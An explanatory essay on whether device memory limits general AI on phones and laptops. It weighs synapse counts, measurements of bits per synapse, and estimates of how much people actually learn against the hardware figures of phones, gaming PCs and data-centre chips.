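# Synapse counts and device memory: whether memory limits general AI on phones and laptops

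## The argument from synapses to phones

The human brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions where nerve cells signal one another. A good phone in 2026 has about 12 gigabytes of working memory. If a person's knowledge is stored in those synapses at about one byte each, and an AI with a person's abilities would need as much memory, then it would need about 8,000 times what the phone has, and a faster processor would not help. People who accept this argument conclude that memory, more than arithmetic or energy, will limit how capable an AI can become on personal hardware.

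The argument concerns general AI on a device. General AI here means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work of a capable adult, including learning unfamiliar tasks. "On a device" means running on a phone, laptop or home computer without help from a server, so an app that sends questions to a data centre doesn't qualify. The AI can be trained anywhere. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, but a company can do the training in a data centre and distribute the result as a file.

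### Neurons, weights and memory

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. When it fires, an electrical pulse runs down a long extension of the cell to its synapses, where it can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often sum up the expected size of that effect in a single number, the synaptic weight (Carlsmith 2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*). The weight changes with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, which is why people look to synapses when they ask where the brain stores what it learns.

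An artificial neural network is based on this idea but has little else in common with biology. It is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight (also called a parameter), a number that training adjusts. A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces of text about three quarters of an English word long. It writes one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again to get the next.

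Running the model takes arithmetic and memory. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. Using a weight once takes two FLOPs, a multiplication and an addition. Each weight usually takes up between half a byte and two bytes. Flash storage, which keeps files and apps when the power is off, is large but slow. Working memory, or DRAM, is smaller and much faster, and the processor reads the weights from it while the model runs. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move from memory to the processor.

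### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument goes like this (10¹⁴ is a hundred trillion, 10¹⁰ is ten billion):

1. What a brain knows and can do resides in about 10¹⁴ synapses.
2. A general AI needs storage of a similar order.
3. A phone has about 10¹⁰ bytes of working memory, and it must reread a model's weights for each token.
4. So memory gives out before arithmetic or energy does.

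The argument contains two objections. The first is that the model doesn't fit in memory. The second is that fetching data from memory is too slow, which applies even to models that do fit. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) works through the speed problem for an ordinary desktop or server processor, which can do about a trillion floating-point operations a second but can fetch only about 50 gigabytes a second from memory. To stay busy, the processor would have to do 20 operations on each byte it fetches. If each weight takes up half a byte and requires two operations, the processor does only four operations per byte and spends most of its time waiting for data.

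Even if a phone could hold 10¹⁴ one-byte weights, reading all of them for each token would take about 17 minutes at 100 gigabytes a second.

### Brains and chips in round numbers

| | Memory (bytes) | Bandwidth (bytes per second) | Arithmetic (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹³–10¹⁴, at up to a byte per synapse | no separate memory to read | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Phone | 10¹⁰ | just under 10¹¹ | 10¹²–10¹³ |
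| Top-end laptop (Nvidia RTX Spark) | 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Gaming PC (Nvidia RTX 5090 card) | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Data-centre chip (Nvidia H100) | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

For the brain, the arithmetic figures are Carlsmith's range for how much would plausibly be enough to match its performance. The phone figures are round numbers for a good handset. For the other machines, *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) gives memory sizes and ratios of arithmetic to bandwidth, mostly from manufacturers' data sheets. The paper promotes a rival chip design, but the comparison here doesn't depend on that. The chip figures count low-precision operations, which makes the chips look slightly better than they should.

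The argument is strongest for the gaming PC. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and a single gaming card nearly reaches that speed. But its memory is about 3,000 times smaller than 10¹⁴ bytes. Carlsmith warns that he assumes sufficient memory and bandwidth, so we can't conclude from his estimate that any particular computer would be enough. The phone falls short in both speed and memory, but further short in memory.

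The H100 holds only 80 gigabytes, which makes it hard to draw a line between personal devices and data centres by the memory of a single chip. If premise 2 is right, no single chip in the table can run a general AI, and a data centre can do so only by joining more than a thousand H100s.

The top row of the table isn't really comparable with the others, because synapses and weights work differently. A synapse stores a strength and applies it in the same place, while a weight is a number that stays in memory until a processor fetches it. A program can also use one stored weight in many places where a brain would need many synapses. Nobody knows how many weights are equivalent to one synapse.

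CW Journal's *When will my Smartphone be smarter than me?*, a magazine piece from before phones ran language models, illustrates how much the assumed conversion rate matters. It reports estimates by James Tagg, a former technology chief at the phone company Truphone. If one logic gate (a handful of transistors) is counted per synapse, phones catch up with the brain in 2038. But a *Paramecium*, a single cell with no neurons, hunts, escapes and apparently learns, and modelling one would take about 100,000 gates. If every cell in the brain needs that many, the date moves to 2080 or later.

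### How to deny each premise

Premise 1 is about where knowledge is stored. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* puts the brain's storage at 10 to 100 terabytes (a terabyte is 10¹² bytes), which it gives as the common view among computational neuroscientists. The estimate comes from multiplying 100 billion neurons by about 1,000 connections each, at one byte per connection. AI Impacts concedes that these assumptions are crude. A synapse may hold more or less than a byte, some synapses seem to hold nothing, synapses don't vary independently of one another, and the brain may store some information elsewhere. At one byte per synapse, AI Impacts' own synapse count would give 180 to 320 terabytes.

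Revising the estimate of how much a synapse stores would still leave the phone far short of memory. The Salk Institute (2024) reported 4.1 to 4.6 bits per synapse, or about half a byte, which reduces the gap from a factor of 8,000 to 4,000.

Premise 2 is much weaker. A system's storage capacity is the most it could hold, and it may have learned far less. An AI also doesn't have to work the way a brain does. The forum post *Is it possible to prevent AGI* (artificial general intelligence) repeats researcher Steve Byrnes's analogy that simulating a brain's neurons to get intelligence is like multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. The post also cites his estimate that a gaming PC with 16 gigabytes of memory would probably be enough for AGI.

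Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, raised a more general objection to reasoning from biology in a written conversation with Richard Ngo in late 2021. He used energy as an example. We know in detail how brains and computers use power, and they use it so differently that you can't learn much about one from the other. In his view, computation seems more comparable only because we don't yet know how a general AI would use it. Ngo, who worked on AI governance, was not persuaded that knowing more detail would reliably move people toward Yudkowsky's view. Learning more about how humans evolved had moved Ngo in the other direction on a related question.

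If Yudkowsky is right, we can't use a synapse count to show that a phone is too small for general AI, or a low estimate of what brains have learned to show that it is big enough.

Defenders of premise 2 can reply that the definition of general AI includes learning unfamiliar tasks, and that learning quickly may depend partly on spare capacity, even if the finished knowledge could be compressed into much less space. An AI on a phone might then have room for everything an expert knows but too little spare memory to learn a new field quickly.

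Critics can dispute premise 3's assumption that a phone must hold every weight in memory and reread all of them for each token, though few would dispute its figure for the size of that memory. Some models divide their weights into blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, according to Yuan and Long, which cuts the reading by a factor of 18. The full set of weights still takes up about 400 gigabytes, even at half a byte per weight, so the weights that don't fit in memory have to go in slower storage or stay off the device.

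Most specialists would accept premise 4 for writing tokens. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) recommends work on memory and on delays between chips, and deliberately leaves out arithmetic. But the premise doesn't hold for every job or every chip. A model reads its prompt many tokens at a time and uses each weight it fetches many times over, so arithmetic is the limit at that stage, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. An assistant that reads long documents and gives one-line answers could spend most of its time on arithmetic.

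Small devices also differ in what limits their speed. *LazyWeights* (2026) compares two small computer boards of the kind used in robots and cameras. On the Orin Nano Super, the time per token depends on the number of bytes read. On the weaker Nano, it depends on the amount of arithmetic, so shrinking the weights saves little time. When a model doesn't fit in the Nano's memory, the main delay is streaming the missing part from storage.

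Fast chips can also lose time waiting for work. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user at a time. An H100 achieved only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the much slower L4 achieved 81%. The paper attributes the H100's low figure to the time the CPU takes to send it each piece of work. This delay is separate from the limits of memory and arithmetic, and better software could remove much of it.

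A program can also do more arithmetic in order to use less memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. Storing all the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which Izhikevich didn't have, so the program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

### Why people ask, and how far apart they are

The question matters mostly because it affects whether governments can control general AI. If general AI needs a data centre, they can watch a limited number of large buildings and the few companies that supply their chips. If it fits on hardware that billions of people already own, only much more intrusive methods would work. In the 2021 conversation, Ngo cited an estimate that better software had cut the hardware needed for a given AI task by a factor of 44 in seven years. Yudkowsky granted that great powers controlling all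 the training chips might keep a well-behaved AI locked up for that long, but worried that after a big enough change in methods they would have to police individual graphics cards. *Is it possible to prevent AGI* argues that it is already too late for hardware limits, because too many ordinary computers are powerful enough.

In the same exchange, Ngo asked how much more anyone could get out of existing hardware with better algorithms. Yudkowsky gave an answer that people still quote. He said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that he "wouldn't be surprised" if the best human ingenuity could achieve was general AI on a home computer from 1995. Such a computer had roughly 8 to 16 megabytes of memory, about a thousandth of what a phone has now.

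Yudkowsky was not making a forecast, though, and guessed that getting close might take a hundred years, or a thousand. The conversation contains no calculation to support the figure. The figure reflects Yudkowsky's low confidence in any minimum hardware requirement, but is of little use for judging phones in the next decade.

People at the other extreme take the synapse count at face value and expect a general AI to need tens of terabytes. The two estimates are six or seven orders of magnitude apart, and a phone's memory falls somewhere between them.

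Another forum post, *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, tries to narrow the range by rating how likely particular machines are to be safe. A Commodore 64, with 64 kilobytes of memory, is almost certainly safe, because a 20,000-word vocabulary wouldn't fit in it without compression, let alone the words' meanings. The post rates a Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer with 8 megabytes, as probably safe because programmers have had that much power for decades without producing general AI. That argument need not persuade Yudkowsky, whose scenario allows a thousand years. The post rates IBM's Watson, which had 16 terabytes in 2011, as probably dangerous, and the Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap hobbyist computer with 4 gigabytes, as "unknown". A 12-gigabyte phone has three times the Pi's memory and less than a thousandth of Watson's.

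## How many synapses a brain has and how much each can store

Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain. Seeing them clearly takes an electron microscope, and researchers can examine only a tiny fraction of a brain that way. The figure of a hundred trillion is therefore extrapolated from samples, and the usual figure for how much each synapse can store is extrapolated from far less tissue.

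### Counting synapses

Most counts rely on stereology, a set of methods for estimating what a solid object contains from thin slices of it. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) applied it to the brains of five young men. The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, which handles much of perception, language and planning. The researchers divided it into four regions and sampled each at random. They estimated each region's volume by laying a grid of points over slices and counting the points that landed on cortex. They estimated the density of synapses by comparing neighbouring slices under the electron microscope and counting only the synapses that appeared in one slice and not the next, so that large and small synapses had the same chance of being counted.

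Multiplying volume by density gave an average of 164 trillion synapses, with a spread of about 17% between brains. The researchers also checked whether synapses disappear between death and preservation by leaving the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs for two days. Synapse density fell by 3.9%, too little to distinguish from chance. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives a total of 150 trillion. The BioNumbers entry *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* breaks the total down into 20 billion neurons with about 7,000 synapses each.

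Researchers can also reconstruct a whole block of tissue and count the synapses in it. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues did this for a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy (*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, 2024). They cut it into 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometres thick, and trained software to find the synapses in the images. The software found 149.9 million. Manual checks showed that it had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses, which make the next neuron more likely to fire, and 35% of the inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. About 3% of its detections were false. The corrected total is 153 million, a third of them inhibitory.

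Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* describes the sample as a millionth of a brain, so scaling up its 153 million synapses gives 153 trillion. This agrees with stereology partly by luck, because much of the brain is white matter, which consists mainly of long-distance fibres and has few synapses. A fairer calculation multiplies the sample's synapse density by the volume of the cortex, roughly half a litre, and gives only 73 trillion.

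*Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979), however, found 1.1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre in adults, more than seven times the density of the 2024 sample. At that density, half a litre of tissue would contain 550 trillion synapses. But the 1979 figure comes from one layer of one part of the frontal lobe, and the 2024 sample had more excitatory synapses in that layer than in most others.

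Estimates of 10¹⁵ or more usually come from multiplying neurons by synapses per neuron. *What is memory?* uses a ratio of 10,000 to 100,000 synapses per neuron, which gives roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ synapses for a brain with about 86 billion neurons. That ratio suits large cortical neurons, but most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum that receive only a handful of connections each. Steve Byrnes prefers a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ mainly for this reason. He also suspects that the higher figure comes partly from rounding up several numbers at once. The direct counts support him. They cover only the neocortex, so the whole brain must have more synapses, but a total ten times higher is unlikely.

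### Twenty-six sizes of spine

*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) contains the best-known measurement of how much a single synapse can store. It studied the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories of facts. Most excitatory synapses there sit on spines, which are tiny knobs on the dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's incoming signals. Stronger synapses have spines with bigger heads, so the volume of the head can be used to estimate the synapse's strength. How much a synapse can store then depends on how precisely the brain controls that volume.

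An ideal test would give two synapses the same history and check whether they ended up the same size. Such pairs occur naturally when one axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's outgoing signals, makes two synapses on the same dendrite, a branch that receives signals. Both synapses then receive the same pulses and share the dendrite's activity.

The team used electron-microscope images to reconstruct a block of tissue measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. It contained 449 synapses, and 287 spines lay entirely inside it. Ten pairs of spines shared both an axon and a dendrite, and tissue from two other rats supplied seven more. The two spine heads in each pair were nearly the same size. Their median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.083, so their volumes typically differed by about 12%. Seventeen random pairs would match this closely only once in 5,000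 draws. Small pairs matched as closely as large ones. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the coefficient was 0.39, and the spines were no more alike than spines picked at random.

The largest heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. To turn this into a number of sizes, Bartol and colleagues assumed that each intended size produces a bell curve of actual sizes, with a spread of 8.3%. They spaced the curves so that neighbours overlapped by 31%, at which point an ideal observer would assign a spine to the right curve 69% of the time. Each size is then about 17% bigger than the one below, and the number that fit in the range is:

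N = ln 60 / ln 1.17 ≈ 26

A choice among 26 sizes carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. A stricter standard, with the observer right 76% of the time, gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. Because the number of bits is a logarithm, doubling the number of sizes would add only one bit.

Bartol and colleagues call 4.7 bits a lower bound, since better measurements might show that the paired spines match even more closely. The sample is a bigger concern than the calculation, because it consists of 17 pairs from one layer of one region in three rats and includes only synapses on spines. In the human sample, a third of the synapses were inhibitory, and most inhibitory synapses aren't on spines. Applying 4.7 bits to every synapse in a human brain assumes that they are all as precise as those in the rat sample.

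### Later measurements

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), including three members of the original team, revised the estimate in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*. They reanalyzed the same block of rat tissue with a method that didn't require them to choose how much the bell curves overlap. They sorted the spines by volume and started a new bin whenever a spine differed from the smallest one in the current bin by more than the typical difference within a pair. They now put that difference at a coefficient of 0.12, using only the ten pairs from the main block. This gave 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4.

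If all 24 sizes were equally common, each synapse would carry log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits. They aren't, and an uneven distribution carries less, because a common size tells an observer less than a rare one. Shannon's entropy formula takes this into account by weighting each size by its frequency p:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

For the observed frequencies, H is 4.1 bits, equivalent to about 17 equally common sizes.

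Samavat and colleagues say that the 2015 method tended to overestimate the number of sizes because it assumed that spines filled the whole range without gaps. It was also sensitive to outliers. Adding a single very large spine from an older study would have raised its count from 26 to 39, but the new method's count only from 24 to 25. In bits, the 2015 estimate would have risen only from 4.7 to 5.3.

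Differences between parts of the brain matter more. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* applied the newer method to the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, and found only 5 synapse sizes and 2 bits per synapse. Half an hour after stimulation that strengthens synapses, the figures had risen to 10 sizes and 3 bits, and the increase lasted for at least two hours. A synapse's capacity therefore varies with its location and recent stimulation, so we can't calculate the brain's total storage by multiplying one measurement by the number of synapses.

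Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected published spine measurements from several mammals. They calculated that a spine's volume or surface area carries 2 to 3 bits, close to the maximum for spines of that average size. They based precision on an estimate of random molecular fluctuations within a spine rather than on matched pairs, so their lower figure partly reflects a different definition of noise. Unlike the rat measurements, their data include human cortex.

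### From bits to terabytes

A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each could hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes. That is roughly 5,000 times the memory of a 12-gigabyte phone. With the stereological count of 164 trillion synapses, the total is 96 terabytes.

Neither figure is close to a petabyte (1,000 terabytes), although the Salk Institute's publicity for the 2015 paper put the brain's memory in the petabyte range. The word "petabyte" doesn't appear in the paper. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a petabyte requires 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses, about ten times the stereological estimate for the neocortex. Even 10¹⁵ synapses would hold only 590 terabytes. The petabyte claim therefore depends on the high synapse count, the weaker part of the calculation, rather than on the measurement of spines.

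Earlier estimates had much less evidence behind them. In *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), the mathematician John von Neumann estimated the brain's memory from the information it takes in rather than from the places that might store it. He assumed that 10 billion nerve cells each take in 14 bits a second for 60 years and that nothing is ever truly forgotten. The result was 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits, or 35 million terabytes. Spread over 10¹⁴ synapses, that would be 2.8 million bits each, about 600,000 times what Bartol and colleagues measured. His estimate is so high mainly because he assumed that nothing is forgotten.

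In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec arrived at a more familiar figure, 100 terabytes, by allowing one byte per synapse. He had separately estimated, by scaling up from the retina, that matching the brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. The two numbers fitted a rule of thumb from the computers of the day, which had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. Moravec took the match as a sign that the rule held for nervous systems too. Today's chips don't follow the rule, and a gaming card does more than 20,000 operations a second for each byte of memory it has.

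### Why the brain probably stores much less

The 4.7 bits may be a lower bound on how precisely the brain sets a synapse, but the 59 terabytes are closer to an upper bound on what synaptic strengths store. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains that counting a synapse's possible states gives the information available to an ideal observer who can inspect it directly, whereas a brain has to recover its memories from the firing of neurons.

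That firing is noisy because a synapse often fails to release any chemical when a pulse arrives. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many pulses it would take to average out this one source of noise to the precision they measured. A synapse that responds half the time needs 145 pulses, and one that responds a tenth of the time needs about 1,300. At one pulse a second, that takes between 2 and 22 minutes. A synapse can adjust its size over that time, but a person has to recognise a face much faster, so much of the precision in any one synapse can't be used for such quick tasks. Neurons can recover some of it by adding up the signals from many synapses at once.

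A spread of sizes doesn't prove that synapses store information either. Karbowski and Urban found the most entropy in spine length, at 4 to 5 bits. But in the rat tissue, the length of the spine's neck was one of the few features that did not match between paired synapses with the same history, so most of that variation probably records nothing about experience. The volume of the spine's head did match, which makes the paired measurements more convincing than entropy alone. Even so, a record of a synapse's recent activity isn't necessarily usable knowledge.

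Spines also come and go. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* cites turnover of up to 15% a day in the sensory cortex of rodents and 5% a day in the motor cortex. *The Mind-Brain Relationship as a Mathematical Problem* cites a far slower rate in mice, with 4% of axonal boutons (the sending side of synapses) changing over a few months. Small spines can disappear within days while large ones can last for months or years, according to Karbowski and Urban, so the fast rates mostly describe a minority of spines that change quickly. If all spines were equally at risk, losing 15% a day would leave fewer than 1% of them after a month. Memories that last for decades must be stored in the stable spines, or in patterns spread over many synapses.

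*Formation and Maintenance of Robust Long-Term Information Storage* presents a model of the second kind, in which groups of synapses jointly preserve the information about which neurons are connected, even as individual spines are replaced. The model works when two neurons tend to share either several synapses or none, and it uses several synapses to store what one could have stored. It is unclear how common such groups are in people. In the human sample, 96.5% of detected connections had only one synapse, though broken axon tracings inflate that share. When Shapson-Coe and colleagues corrected one axon by hand, 28% of its partners had more than one synapse from it. They had picked that axon because it made an unusually strong connection, so the typical share is probably lower.

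The 59 terabytes also include the capacity of innate synapses, which form during development and never change with experience. These synapses hold nothing learned, and they can't hold much inherited information either, because the whole human genome fits in less than a gigabyte.

### How much a network can retrieve

In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield proposed a simple model of memory retrieval, a network in which every neuron connects to every other. Learning a pattern strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together, and the network can later restore the whole pattern from a damaged copy. With N neurons, it can hold about 0.14 N random patterns before they interfere too much for the network to recall them. Each pattern has N bits and the network has about N² synapses, so it stores about 0.14 bits per synapse.

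In 1988, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner showed that even with the best possible learning rule, a neuron with N adjustable inputs can learn at most about 2N random yes-or-no responses, which is 2 bits per synapse. This limit holds even if each synapse has unlimited precision, so a synapse with 26 reliable sizes still can't contribute more than 2 bits of retrievable memory in her model.

| Basis for the estimate | Bits per synapse | Total for 10¹⁴ synapses | Number of 12 GB phones |
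|---|---|---|---|
| 26 sizes in rat hippocampus | 4.7 | 59 TB | 4,900 |
| Entropy of the same spines, 2024 method | 4.1 | 51 TB | 4,300 |
| Spine volumes and areas across mammals | 2–3 | 25–38 TB | 2,100–3,100 |
| Gardner's limit on retrieval | 2 | 25 TB | 2,100 |
| Hopfield's network | 0.14 | 1.8 TB | 150 |

These models are far simpler than brains, and changing their details changes the totals. *The storage and recall of memories in the hippocampo-cortical system* reports that, in a model of the hippocampus, the number of retrievable patterns grows with the number of modifiable synapses on each neuron, and grows further when fewer neurons are active in each pattern. But sparser patterns carry fewer bits each, so the information per synapse doesn't rise proportionally. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014) therefore calculate patterns and bits separately in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic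 Binary Synapses*.

More precise synapses may not help a real brain remember much more. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) models synapses that have only a few fixed strengths and automatically overwrite old memories with new ones. These synapses store about as much as synapses with unlimited gradations, as long as the number of synapses per neuron doesn't exceed a limit comparable to the number in real brains. If this holds outside the model, whether a spine has 10 sizes or 26 makes little difference to how much a person can remember.

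*Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2025) calculated how much information single synapses, pairs and larger groups give about the data that a Hopfield network has learned. It found synergy, meaning that a group can give more information than its members do separately. Adding up the information from each synapse alone would therefore underestimate a network's memory. But synergy can't raise the total above the sum of what the synapses can physically hold, so it doesn't change the 59-terabyte ceiling for synaptic strengths.

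### What the count leaves out

The ceiling covers only the strengths of existing synapses. A brain could also store information in which neurons it connects, because learning can create and remove synapses as well as resize them. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats this as a separate capacity, which is at most the logarithm of the number of places where a new synapse could grow. If an axon could connect to any of 100 nearby targets, the choice of target could store up to 6.6 bits, more than the synapse's strength. Strength and location together could then store up to 11.3 bits per synapse, or 141 terabytes for the brain.

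Samavat and colleagues add that the chemical and structural state of a synapse could hold information that isn't reflected in the size of its spine. Neither addition has been measured in people. The 100 targets are only an illustration, and many contacts may be accidental. In the human sample, most of the connections made by the hand-corrected axon looked incidental, as if it had formed synapses with whatever dendrites lay in its path.

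## How much information a person has learned

The 59 terabytes calculated from synapse sizes are the brain's storage capacity. What a person has actually learned may take up far less space after ideal compression. Premise 2, that a general AI needs about as much storage as a brain, is easy to defend if brains are nearly full, but requires some other justification if they are nearly empty.

### Landauer's two bits per second

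In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, estimated how much people store in memory without counting synapses. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that he treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared what went in with what came out. In the experiments he used, his own and other people's, volunteers read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. Many questions were true-or-false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory could earn a mark. Often a second group took the same test without having seen or heard the material, and the difference in scores showed how much the first group had remembered rather than guessed.

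Converting a score into bits requires a model of memory. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes Landauer's model for pictures, in which the brain gives each picture a random code. Suppose you have seen 1,000 pictures and stored each as a 10-bit code. Only 1,024 such codes exist, so a new picture's code has a 62% chance of matching one you have already stored, and you would often "recognise" pictures you had never seen. With 14-bit codes, the chance falls to 6%. The rate of these errors therefore shows how long the codes must be. Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per item, and later experiments on adults and young children gave results within that range.

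Landauer then divided the amount remembered by the time people had spent studying. The result was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, someone who studied 16 hours a day for 70 years would learn about 3 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.4 gigabytes, which is about one-thirtieth of the memory in a 12-gigabyte phone. Merkle gives Landauer's total as somewhat over 10⁹ bits.

Because the tests came after a delay, the 2 bits per second already exclude whatever people forgot in the first minutes or days. Forgetting over decades would lower the total. If the average memory lasted ten years, an adult would hold only about 50 megabytes at any one time. People also don't spend every waking hour studying as hard as a volunteer in an experiment.

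Including other omitted knowledge would raise the total. Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle, and a test can detect only the knowledge it covers. Merkle considers the figure accurate to within a factor of ten or so. The figure estimates how much people remember, not the cognitive capacities behind memory. When Hunter responded to the estimate in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), Landauer made this distinction in the title of his reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

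Mollica and Piantadosi made a narrower estimate of what an English-speaking adult knows about how the language works. They assumed a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms and added up the bits needed for sounds, word forms, meanings, word frequencies and grammar. For word frequencies, they asked 251 people which of two words was more common. The answers were right 76.6% of the time, about what you would expect if people sorted words into four levels of frequency, which takes 2 bits per word. Meanings take far more, 12 million bits for the whole vocabulary if each meaning is a position in a space of 300 dimensions, at roughly 1 bit per dimension. They estimated that grammar takes fewer than a thousand bits.

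The total for language is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, with an upper bound of 5 megabytes. These figures include the information needed to tell an accordion, for example, from other things, but not what else a person knows about accordions. Even so, they make it hard to argue that language itself fills the brain's memory.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews nearly a century of measurements of how fast people can take in information and act on it, and concludes that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, and each character carries only about 1 bit because English is so predictable.

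Memory contests are more relevant here because competitors have to retain the information. One champion memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. Another memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds and recalled it after a five-minute wait. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so that champion took in about 18 bits per second.

At 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, a person would acquire 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister add 0.8 gigabytes for the genome and compare the total of about 5 gigabytes with a synaptic capacity of 50 terabytes. By these figures, the brain has 10,000 times as much capacity as it ever needs.

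The 4 gigabytes are meant as a generous upper limit, but some of the rates in the same review would give higher totals. At the card champion's actual speed, the total would be 7 gigabytes. The review also lists reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, and a century of non-stop reading at the top rate would come to 18 gigabytes, more than the phone has. But people forget most of what they read, so Landauer's 2 bits per second is a better guide to how much they retain.

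*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the 10-bit figure as contested and puts conscious, one-thing-at-a-time thinking at tens of bits per second. Part of the disagreement is over what to count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure covers only information that changes the outcome of a task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories.

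The signals that keep someone upright mostly use what the person has already learned, so a high signal rate doesn't mean the person is storing new information at that rate. Learning to walk does store information, but neither Landauer's tests nor the 10-bit rate measures how much.

Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious learning adds little information. In their example, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly reorganised to match. Allowing for head tilt, the kittens saw edges within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180. Learning that range perfectly would add log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The calculation is persuasive for simple statistics that are the same all over an image, but it doesn't cover learning to recognise thousands of faces or play the violin.

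### Byrnes's ten gigabytes

Steve Byrnes, whose estimate for a gaming PC came up earlier, used a language model as his measuring stick. His calculation in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) has four steps:

1. At least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores things that a language model also stores, such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and facts about insects. Byrnes bases this on brain scans and on studies of people with brain damage.
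2. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. Byrnes guesses that it would still work nearly as well if compressed to 100 gigabytes, and that it would then hold 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. A person's share is therefore 1 gigabyte, or about 10¹⁰ bits.
3. If the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the whole holds 10 gigabytes, or about 10¹¹ bits.
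4. Divided among 10¹⁴ synapses, that is 0.001 bits per synapse.

As a check, Byrnes points out that accumulating 10 gigabytes would mean permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years. He thinks this rate is, if anything, too high. It is 50 times Landauer's rate and 10 times Zheng and Meister's.

The result depends most on Byrnes's guess that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as a person. If the ratio were 10, the brain would hold 100 gigabytes, and if it were 1,000, the brain would hold 1 gigabyte. Byrnes says he is open to arguments that his guess is far off. The other estimates suggest that his figure is high, since he allows a gigabyte for language and general knowledge alone, more than twice what a person would learn in total over a lifetime at Landauer's rate.

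Step 3 is harder to check, because the rest of the cortex handles functions such as vision, hearing and movement. Byrnes defends it by arguing that engineers have built models that recognise speech, label images or control a robot decently well, and he believes that each could be compressed to less than a gigabyte. If the brain really stores hundreds or thousands of gigabytes, he asks, what is all that information? One commenter replied that Byrnes was assuming his conclusion, because the capacity needed to match human ability is the hardest part of the question. A model that does a decent job may need much less storage than one that performs as well as a person.

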